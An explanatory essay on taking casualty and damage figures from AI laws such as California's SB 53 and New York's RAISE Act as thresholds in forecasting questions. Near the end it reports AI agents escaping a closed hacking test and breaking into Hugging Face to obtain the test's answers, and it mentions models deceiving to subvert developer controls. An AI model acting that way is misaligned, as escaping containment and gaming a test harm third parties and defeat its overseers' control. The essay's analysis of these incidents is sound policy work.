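# Using casualty and damage figures from AI laws as thresholds in forecasting questions

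## What does it mean to take a forecasting threshold from a law?

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with a probability, such as "Will Brent crude oil top $140 a barrel before May 2022?" Once the event has happened or the deadline has passed, somebody resolves the question by checking the facts and declaring the answer yes or no. Forecasters can then keep score, because someone who gave 90% to things that happened and 10% to things that didn't has done better than someone who gave everything 50%.

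Some of these questions are about disasters caused by AI. Their writers have to decide how many deaths or how much damage counts as a disaster, and there is no natural figure to use. Legislators have had to make a similar choice. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" using two figures: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed, used a figure of $500 million. Legal figures are numbers like these, taken from a statute or from a bill, whether or not it became law. A question writer can copy one instead of inventing one.

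### Who asks, and why they need a number

Much public forecasting about AI happens on open websites such as Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus users submit probabilities without betting, and the site combines them into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Moderators review proposed questions, and only administrators can resolve them. Manifold is a prediction market where users bet play money on yes or no, and the price serves as the probability. Anyone can open a market, and the person who opens it normally decides how it resolves.

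Researchers also put questions to fixed panels. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is hard to forecast because definitions of catastrophe vary widely. An expert study reported by the University of Queensland (2026) defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which covers one round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people.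 Under SB 53, serious injury to more than 50 people is enough. We therefore learn very little from a forecaster's answer of "5%" until we know which definition she had in mind.

The panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills around a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

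A question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether it ends as yes or no. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus recommends checking them with the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One of the site's examples of a failure is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". A question about a "catastrophe" fails in the same way, since the clairvoyant could see every detail of the future and still not know what to answer.

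Forecasters bear the consequences when a question can't be resolved clearly. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and says that if two people read them carefully but interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of her own. If the facts remain unclear, the administrators resolve the question as "Ambiguous" and nobody gets a score. This could easily happen under a $1 billion criterion if damage estimates for an AI disaster ranged from $800 million to $1.3 billion.

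A threshold in a question's resolution criteria is the number of casualties or the amount of damage that an event must reach for the question to resolve yes. Here, a casualty is a person killed or seriously injured, so an event's casualty count is never lower than its death count.

A numerical threshold can't determine by itself how a question resolves, though. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat at a menu price below $100. Despite the precise price, it was still unclear by late 2021 how the bet should resolve, because the parties had not defined "restaurant" or "regularly sell", and an arbiter had to settle it. In the discussion *What could small scale disasters from AI look like*, a forecaster asked for help with a draft question about an AI event causing 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A commenter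 brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software that people blame for more than 100 deaths, and asked how much AI a similar system would need to contain before its crashes counted. The answer depends on the scope conditions, which are everything in a definition apart from the numbers: which AI systems, what kind of conduct, what causal role, and which exclusions.

### Two figures joined by "or"

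A forecasting question that uses SB 53's pair of figures as its threshold resolves yes if there are enough casualties or enough damage. The probability of a yes is therefore at least as high as the probability of the more likely of the two. If almost every plausible billion-dollar AI accident is a cyberattack that hurts nobody, the question is mostly about cyberattacks, even if its title suggests otherwise.

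A question that uses the law's thresholds also doesn't combine casualties with damage. An accident that kills 40 people, injures nobody else and destroys $900 million of property falls short of both thresholds, so the question resolves no. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage toward a $1 billion total, so the same accident comes to $1.3 billion and exceeds the threshold.

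The meaning of a dollar threshold also depends on which year's dollars it uses. Nominal dollars are counted at face value when the damage occurs, while real dollars are adjusted for inflation to a stated base year. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* gives its damage figure in 2021 dollars, so the figure is real. SB 53's $1 billion has no base year or inflation adjustment, so it is nominal.

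### Three degrees of borrowing

Someone who announces that a question "uses the SB 53 threshold" may have borrowed a good deal or almost nothing. The least a writer can take is the number alone. She keeps the 50 and the $1 billion and chooses for herself what to count:

> Before January 1, 2031, will AI systems materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in economic damage?

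She can also take the number with its unit and counting rule. SB 53's wording, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, covers serious injuries as well as deaths, limits the damage to property, and ties the harm to a single incident:

> Before January 1, 2031, will AI systems materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss?

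Or she can take the whole definition, scope conditions included:

> Before January 1, 2031, will a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, with a frontier model materially contributing to the harm? The model must have contributed by (a) giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (b) carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it; or (c) evading the control of its developer or user. This question uses the definitions and exclusions in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code as they stood on December 1, 2026.

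The phrase "materially contribute" comes from SB 53 and, strictly speaking, belongs with the scope conditions. All three versions include it so that the causal test stays the same while the rest changes. Here is how each version would apply to four imaginary events, assuming damage stays far below $1 billion unless the description gives a figure.

| Imaginary event | Number alone | Number with counting rule | Whole definition |
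|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance software contributes to 60 separate crashes over four years, with one death in each | Yes | No | No |
| A group releases a nerve agent made with a frontier model's expert-level help; 12 people die and 70 suffer serious injuries | No | Yes | Yes, unless the model only repeated publicly accessible information |
| A specialised railway-signalling AI fails and 80 people die in a collision | Yes | Yes | No |
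| A frontier model, acting without human oversight, attacks a payment network; shops lose $3 billion in sales | Yes | Disputable | Disputable |

The counting rule excludes slow accumulations of harm, such as the crashes, because it requires a single incident, but it includes events with few deaths, such as the nerve agent case, because it also counts serious injuries. So a forecaster can't know whether the rule will raise or lower her probability until she has considered what AI disasters would look like.

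Adding the scope conditions can only remove events, so the whole-definition version cannot be more probable than the counting-rule version. The size of the gap is harder to estimate, but it could be large. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, forecasters most commonly expected a major AI harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An accidental malfunction in a power grid probably fits none of SB 53's three kinds of conduct, even if a frontier model was running the grid.

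In the payment network case, it is unclear whether lost sales count as a loss of property under SB 53, which covers both tangible and intangible property. Many writers would never notice this ambiguity because summaries of the law tend to omit it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the figure as $1 billion in "economic damages", which plainly includes the lost sales. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives the casualty threshold as "more than fifty deaths" and omits serious injuries.

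The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the threshold as "50 or more people", but the act requires more than 50. It also lists help with weapons, unsupervised crimes and loss of control as alternatives to the 50 casualties, whereas the act requires the casualties to result from one of these kinds of conduct. On the paper's reading, a model that evaded its developer's control would meet the definition even if it hurt nobody. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly keeps the bill's wording, so a text like that is a better source for a writer who needs more than the number.

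Even the full legal text needs some rewriting before anyone can forecast on it. The law defines a "foreseeable and material risk", and a risk can exist for years without causing any harm. The corresponding event appears elsewhere in the act, which counts harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized as one kind of "critical safety incident". A question writer who turns the risk into an event also has to decide whether to keep "foreseeable". If it stays, someone will have to judge after a disaster whether people could have foreseen it.

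The act does not define "serious injury", so a writer who borrows the casualty count with its unit must supply a definition. She must also name the right section of the code. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* has a parallel set of definitions, and its list of incidents refers to "foundation models", a broader class than frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The example question includes a date because, starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Without a fixed date, it would be unclear whether a later amendment changed the question too.

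### What there is to weigh

Officials may find a forecast easier to use if its threshold is a size of harm that legislators thought worth writing into law. The figure may also matter outside the state that chose it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have frameworks inspired by SB 53.

When two platforms use the same threshold, readers can also compare their forecasts and learn something from the difference. Forecasters have wanted common definitions for some time, and Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines* are part of an attempt to build a shared dictionary of them, with version numbers like those of software. A figure already written into law is a candidate for such a definition, although the table above shows that two questions can use the same number and still be about different events.

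Any cutoff is arbitrary, since a threshold of more than 50 casualties treats 50 and 51 as different in kind. A cutoff borrowed from a law was also chosen by legislators for their own purposes. In July 2025, the threshold in the draft of SB 53 before the California State Assembly was "more than 100 people", while the enacted law has 50. A question writer who copied the number that summer would have used a figure that is not in the statute.

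The last consideration is whether the threshold stays stable over time. Many AI questions form a question series, in which somebody asks the same question repeatedly, or keeps it open for years, so that changes in the forecast can be read as changes in belief. Inflation makes those changes harder to interpret when the threshold is in nominal dollars, because the same physical damage costs more each year and the threshold becomes easier to reach. Replacing the threshold also makes forecasts harder to compare. Metaculus strongly discourages changes to a question once it has opened, since they could alter details that earlier forecasters relied on. If California amends its figure, a single question that borrowed it can't both match the law and stay comparable with earlier forecasts.

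## Which figures do AI laws and bills use, and where did they come from?

In two years, American AI bills went from giving no casualty number to using 100 and then 50, and their damage figure doubled from $500 million to $1 billion. The changes are easy to date, but for most of the figures nobody seems to have given a reason publicly.

### California: from "mass casualties" to "more than 50"

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against large-scale harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyses the March 2024 version. In that version, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counted if it caused "mass casualties". A cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or conduct by an autonomous model that would be criminal if a human did it, counted if it did at least $500 million of damage. An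 attack on hospital computers that killed 300 patients and cost $50 million would have fallen below that figure, and could have qualified only under a catch-all for "comparably severe threats". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that by June the bill also covered cyberattacks and autonomous crimes that caused mass casualties.

Both houses of the California Legislature passed the final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in August 2024. The bill doesn't define "mass casualties", so a question writer can borrow only its damage figure of $500 million. That figure was not a strict cutoff, because the bill also covered "other grave harms" of comparable severity. It would also have risen with inflation, unlike the figure in SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the long extract from his veto message that the Assembly committee later reprinted,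 he objects to rules that target large models regardless of their use, and he doesn't mention the harm figures.

SB 53 was Wiener's second attempt. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill as it stood on July 8, 2025 set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, counting harm to people's rights over money as well as property. That draft let harm add up across a whole scheme or "course of conduct" and not only within one incident. The September 5 version lowered the casualty figure to more than 50 people, kept the $1 billion figure but applied it to damage to or loss of property, and counted only harm from a "single incident". That version became law on September 29, 2025, and took effect on January 1, 2026.

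Lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 made the threshold easier to reach, but narrowing the counting rule made it harder. Suppose a frontier model acting without oversight defrauds 2,000 companies of $600,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Under the July wording, this is clearly a scheme or course of conduct that exceeds the damage figure. Under the enacted wording, it exceeds the figure only if the 2,000 thefts count as a single incident.

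### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) changed in a similar way a few months later. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) gives the original threshold as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. California's July draft had almost the same threshold but required more than 100 casualties.

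Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it the following year. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's single-incident rule and its figures of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk.

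Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, on July 6, 2026. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) groups its definition of catastrophic risk with theirs, including the single-incident rule, but doesn't give the Illinois numbers. A question writer who wants to cite Illinois should check the enacted text rather than assume the numbers are 50 and $1 billion, because they have changed so often elsewhere.

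### Proposals without the force of law

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They wanted comments on the 269-page discussion draft before formally introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely matches those of the states, but it omits the words "single incident". The 2,000 thefts might therefore count together under the federal draft even though they might not in California. A forecaster can learn little from the size of the damage figure without knowing which harms can be added together to reach it.

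The draft would also bar states, for three years, from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the figure of 50 could remain in California's code even if the state could not enforce the rules that use it. This is still hypothetical. In July 2026, members of the House introduced a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

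Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, published a framework in June for what governments should require of companies like itself. The main text uses only the phrase "significant death, injury, or damage", but in a footnote Anthropic recommends a definition in line with SB 53. SB 53 regulates Anthropic, which had supported the bill, so the recommendation is an endorsement of California's definition and not an independent estimate of what the threshold should be.

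The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, chose different figures for its model bill of July 2026, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which has a blank for the name of a state. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had taken every reasonable care. Such harm means 100 or more deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, for which the bill gives no number.

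| Text and date | Casualties | Damage | What may be added together | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, August 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million | A series of cyberattacks | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, draft of July 8, 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | Replaced by later amendments |
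| SB 53, California, enacted September 29, 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, signed December 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No single-incident rule | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, amended March 27, 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One incident | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
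| Great American AI Act, federal draft, June 4, 2026 | Largely follows the state definitions | Largely follows the state definitions | No single-incident rule | Discussion draft; a House bill of July 2026 draws on it |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | None of its own; recommends SB 53's definition | None of its own; recommends SB 53's definition | As in SB 53 | Company proposal |
| SB 315, Illinois, signed July 6, 2026 | Modelled on California and New York | Modelled on California and New York | One incident | Signed into law |
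| Future of Life Institute's model bill, July 2026 | 100 or more deaths, or 500 or more injured or ill | More than $1 billion | Harm over any 12 months | Template for state legislators |

At least two enacted laws, California's and New York's, use the same casualty and damage figures of more than 50 people and more than $1 billion. The second version of New York's law copies California's, so the match is weak evidence that the two legislatures independently thought 50 was the right number.

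### How SB 53 counts

SB 53 is the text question writers are most likely to copy, and its exact wording matters. "More than 50 people" means at least 51, and damage of exactly $1 billion isn't enough.

SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an incident that kills 20 people and seriously injures 31 others reaches its threshold. Someone who dies after a month in hospital counts once. The Future of Life Institute's model bill has separate figures for deaths and injuries. An incident with 60 deaths and 300 serious injuries falls short of both, although it has seven times as many casualties as SB 53 requires.

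Only property counts towards SB 53's damage figure, including intangible property, which could mean software or a patent. In AGORA's copy of the act, a separate section excludes any loss in the value of equity. If a cyberattack destroys $300 million of equipment and the victim's shares lose $5 billion in value, the total for SB 53 is $300 million. The exclusion matters when resolving a question because the first dollar figure in the news could easily be the fall in the share price.

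The casualties or damage must arise from a single incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), which covers the final version, applies that phrase to both casualties and damage. This is the more natural reading, although the phrase comes after both figures and could be read as applying to the property damage alone. The act doesn't define "incident", provide a method for valuing property, set a date after which a late death stops counting, or require the victims to be in California. A question writer needs to settle the first three points. The lack of a location requirement may surprise forecasters who assume that a state law counts only the state's residents.

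SB 53 also sets a $500 million annual revenue threshold, above which a company becomes a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. This figure is easy to confuse with the $500 million in SB 1047, which was for damage.

Even people close to the bill shorten its threshold incorrectly. The opening summary of the September analysis gives it as "more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage", which leaves out injuries, although the full wording appears a page later.

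### A risk in the law, an event in the question

SB 53 uses the figures to define a risk, so they mainly determine which dangers large developers have to assess, manage and write about. The law doesn't impose a penalty simply because more than 50 people are hurt. The event that corresponds to this risk is harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the law treats as one kind of critical safety incident.

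That clause has no number of its own. Suppose a company identifies a material risk that its model would help somebody release a nerve agent in a crowded station, and somebody then does so, killing or seriously injuring 15 people. One could say that the risk materialized with fewer victims than the company feared, or that it didn't materialize because the statute defines the risk as one of more than 50 casualties. A forecasting question should avoid this ambiguity by stating how many casualties the event itself must cause.

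A California report of a critical safety incident is also not enough to resolve a question, because the term covers much smaller events. Loss of control of a frontier model qualifies if it causes one death or one bodily injury. Some deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls qualifies even if nobody is hurt.

Official confirmation may also be hard to get. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year. Journalists would surely cover an explosion that killed 60 people, but a $1.1 billion loss of data spread across several companies that don't want to discuss it would be harder to confirm. The summary may not give enough detail to resolve a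 question about it.

### Why 50, 100, $500 million or $1 billion?

The legislative record has plenty of reasoning about the computing-power threshold that brings a model under the law. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 set this threshold at 10^26 operations because the largest existing models had probably used about 10^25, and tests of those models showed warning signs about much larger ones. In discussing the $500 million damage figure, the committee said only that the level of harm is "substantial".

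One supporter, the Future of Life Institute, told the committee that $500 million was "remarkably high" and that developers would struggle to assess it in early testing. It wanted the bill to cover cyberattacks and autonomous crimes without any minimum amount of damage. Two years later, its own model bill had a figure twice as large. The two positions can be reconciled, because SB 1047 required developers to predict damage before releasing a model, whereas the model bill assigns liability after the damage has happened and can be added up. The model bill also lets harm accumulate over a year and has the infrastructure provision with no minimum. Still, the institute was the main critic of a legal figure, and it left no argument for a better one.

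The closest thing to a reason for SB 53's figures is a sentence in the Assembly committee's July analysis. After citing 100 people and $1 billion, the analysis says that "this high threshold" captures "only the most dire situations". That is a reason to choose a high number, but it would support 75 or 500 people equally well. The September analysis, written after the casualty figure had fallen to 50, omits the July sentence.

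The strangest change was the halving of the casualty figure, which widened the bill. The September analysis lists more than a dozen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, but it omits the halving. Wiener didn't mention it either when he went through the late amendments at the September 11 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the same hearing that the final amendments came out of negotiations with the governor's administration and other interested parties. Perhaps someone accepted the single-incident rule in exchange for a lower casualty figure. That would fit the timing, but there is no direct evidence for it.

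In the letter that the September analysis quotes at length, opposing business groups complained about company size, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but did not challenge the 50 or $1 billion figures.

The Assembly committee quotes advice from the working group of experts that Newsom set up after his veto, but none of the quoted advice includes a casualty or damage figure. The committee introduces the definition of catastrophic risk with the group's advice to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already posed. This helps to explain the kinds of conduct in the definition, since the committee argues that each one used to require expert knowledge. It can't explain the number in the definition, because a model could add to the risk of an attack that kills ten people or one that kills a million.

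Only New York's change has a clear purpose. Cooley explains that most of the 2026 amendments bring the state into line with California, which accounts for New York's figure of 50 but not California's. One state may also have taken the earlier figure of 100 from the other, since their bills were so similar in 2025. However, the Assembly committee names SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act and the working group's report as the inspirations for SB 53, and doesn't include New York's bill.

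I suspect the exact numbers didn't matter much to the people negotiating them. When a legislator at the September hearing asked for the worst scenario, Wiener talked about weapons of mass destruction and attacks that shut down the banking system or the electric grid. Such harms could far exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion, so any threshold near those figures would have covered them. The number matters more to a forecaster, because many possible accidents would cause between 50 and 100 casualties. She can cite 50 as the figure in California law, but she can't claim that the state derived it from a study of AI disasters.

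### What the annual review covers

SB 53's review clause requires California's Department of Technology to make annual recommendations about only three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These determine which models and companies the law regulates. The department has no duty to reconsider the definition of "catastrophic risk", which contains the 50 and $1 billion figures.

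The clause tells the department to consider "similar thresholds" in federal law and international standards for managing catastrophic risk. In context, those thresholds relate to the same three definitions, though the wording is easy to misread. In discussing how to decide which models to cover, the working group had recommended ways to update "specific quantitative values" as the technology changed. The Legislature applied that advice to model coverage but not to the harm figures.

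The department can only make recommendations, and changing any of the definitions takes a new law. Legislators can amend the casualty figure without waiting for a review, as they did between July and September 2025. A question writer who wants to know whether the figure is still 50 will therefore have to watch for amending bills, because the department's annual report might not mention the figure.

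## Does a legal figure make a forecast more useful to policymakers?

A figure that came out of a negotiation could still be the right one for a forecast if officials already work with it. The argument for copying SB 53's threshold is that the law makes developers assess risks of a stated size, so a forecast at that size estimates the same thing they are assessing. Legislators, regulators and insurers could then use the forecast without converting it from another definition of a disaster.

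### What developers assess

SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. In AGORA's copy of the act, the framework must describe how the company defines and assesses "thresholds" for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. These thresholds concern what a model can do, so a company could test whether its model helps a novice make a nerve agent without estimating how likely an attack with it is or how many people would die.

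The law also lets the company choose its methods. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain that the law sets no standards for what a framework must contain but requires the company to follow the framework it publishes.

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3 Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was over OpenAI's own framework, which requires special safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk. The group said the model had reached that level and the safeguards seemed to be missing. OpenAI read the framework's wording differently, and neither side's argument depended on whether the chance of 51 casualties was 1% or 10%.

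A company that publicly calls its catastrophic risk negligible when forecasters put it at 5% has not necessarily broken SB 53. The law bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith.

### Same size, different quantity

Even if a developer did estimate the probability of an SB 53-sized event, its estimate would cover only its own models, whereas most public questions cover every company's. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing such an event next year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. The same forecast could also mean that one company is reckless and the other four are safe, and a regulator deciding which company to investigate would need to know which situation it faced.

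The developer also has to look for dangers before it chooses safeguards, because SB 53 ties the safeguards to the results of the assessment, whereas a forecaster predicts what will happen after everyone has taken precautions. The forecaster's probability may be low because the precautions work, so legislators can't use it as evidence that the precautions are unnecessary. They would learn more from two conditional forecasts, one if the law stays in force and one if Congress overrides it. Even then, the difference between the forecasts might not be the effect of the law, since Congress may be more likely to override the law if AI seems safe.

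### What officials have to decide

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. The report's examples of choices facing California are which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents. None of these choices requires officials to pick a level of harm.

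Supporters and critics of California's AI law both treat information as its main product. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope and predicts that its frameworks and reports will help policymakers refine their laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes the law for providing only "disclosure of intentions". Forecasts could add to this evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach, already uses modelling and simulations as well as empirical research.

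A forecast at the legal figure would be very well suited to deciding whether to regulate models that SB 53 doesn't cover. In the findings at the start of the law, the Legislature says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may be needed then. Forecasters could estimate the probability that a model outside the law's coverage will contribute to more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. This question is worth asking because, as Singer and Phillips-Robins note, DeepSeek's latest models in 2025 fell below the law's computing threshold, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

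The forecast could also inform the Department of Technology's annual review of the coverage definitions, in which the department must consider input from academics and others. If the forecast for uncovered models rose from 2% to 15%, that would be an argument for widening the definitions. Copying the law's figure is useful here because the question writer wants to know whether a danger the state already regulates has spread to models the law doesn't cover.

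### From a probability to an expected loss

Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that at least one AI incident will cause more than $1 billion in property damage in the next ten years. If such incidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per year, the chance of ten years without one is e^(−10r). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

r = −ln(0.8) / 10 ≈ 0.0223,

or about one incident every 45 years. Each incident costs more than $1 billion, so the expected loss is at least 0.0223 × $1 billion, or about $22 million a year.

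Most of this minimum doesn't depend on assuming a constant rate. A 20% chance of losing at least $1 billion over the decade is an expected loss of at least $200 million, or $20 million a year on average. The other $2 million a year comes from the possibility of more than one incident.

The timing is much less certain. If the rate doubles every two years, the same ten-year forecast of 20% implies a chance of about 0.3% in the first year and 6.5% in the tenth. An official who spread the risk evenly across the ten years would overestimate the first year's risk about sevenfold.

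The minimum could justify some spending. If a state security program costs $5 million a year and prevents half of these incidents, it saves at least $11 million a year. But the official can't use the minimum to reject a $50 million program with the same effect, because the true loss could be far higher. He also needs a forecast of how many incidents the program would prevent.

The forecast would be less useful to an insurer because it doesn't show how far damage might exceed the threshold. If the average incident costs $10 billion, the expected loss is $223 million a year, ten times the minimum, but the forecast is still 20%. The insurer would also need to know how much of the damage its policies cover and which of its clients would be liable.

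SB 53's either-or threshold makes the minimum much lower, because an incident that seriously injures 51 people and damages no property also qualifies. If the official values a serious injury at $1 million, the smallest qualifying loss is $51 million, and the minimum expected loss falls to about $1.1 million a year. A question writer who wants officials to calculate losses should therefore ask about casualties and damage separately, even though the law combines them.

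### An incident far below the threshold

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face to get the test's answers. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

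At a legislative hearing in August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He was referring to the definition of a critical safety incident, which doesn't always require 50 casualties. The attack did so little harm that only the category for deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena think that category's requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" would be hard to show in this case.

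Policymakers reacted to the 2026 incident even though the harm was far below the figures in SB 53. California's attorney general announced an investigation, members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined other lawmakers in calling for frontier companies to slow down. This is awkward for a question writer who uses the law's figures as thresholds.

A question with SB 53's threshold might still have been useful that month, because a forecast can change long before the question resolves. Legislators could have seen how seriously forecasters took OpenAI's disclosure by checking whether the probability of an SB 53-sized event by 2031 had jumped, say from 20% to 30%, or stayed the same. But they wouldn't have learned how likely another escape was, which a question writer could have asked about directly.

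Arnold and Llerena want companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Question writers can apply a similar test to their own questions.

### How much would the answer teach anyone?

Questions about rare disasters usually resolve no, and forecasters learn little from an answer they expected. A legislator might be undecided between two experts, one who sees a 2% chance each year of an event that meets SB 53's threshold and one who sees a 0.5% chance. After five years without such an event, the probability that the first expert is right would fall only from 50% to 48%. A single event in the first year would raise it from 50% to 80%.

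The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this kind of informativeness. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking each person for plausible events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A team of writers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute forecasting each question, and the researchers used these forecasts and other ratings to choose a smaller set for closer study.

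They then compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Seven or eight superforecasters rated each question by estimating how likely a yes was and how it would change their estimate of extinction risk. The researchers calculated the question's "value of information", which is the average size of the change in belief, weighted by the probability of each answer:

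VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here c is a yes answer to the question and U is extinction. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ: D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). They reported the result as a percentage of the maximum, which a question would reach only if its answer revealed for certain whether extinction will happen.

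Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

The ninefold result is weak evidence. There were so few raters that one person could have a large effect on it. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to AI systems locking many people out of things like their bank accounts or elections, but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That question scored 25% of the maximum for this person and averaged 3.6% across the group. The comparison also favoured the interview questions, because the same superforecasters' quick ratings had helped to select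 some of them, whereas the researchers chose the popular questions for their number of users. McCaslin and colleagues ask readers not to treat the comparison as decisive.

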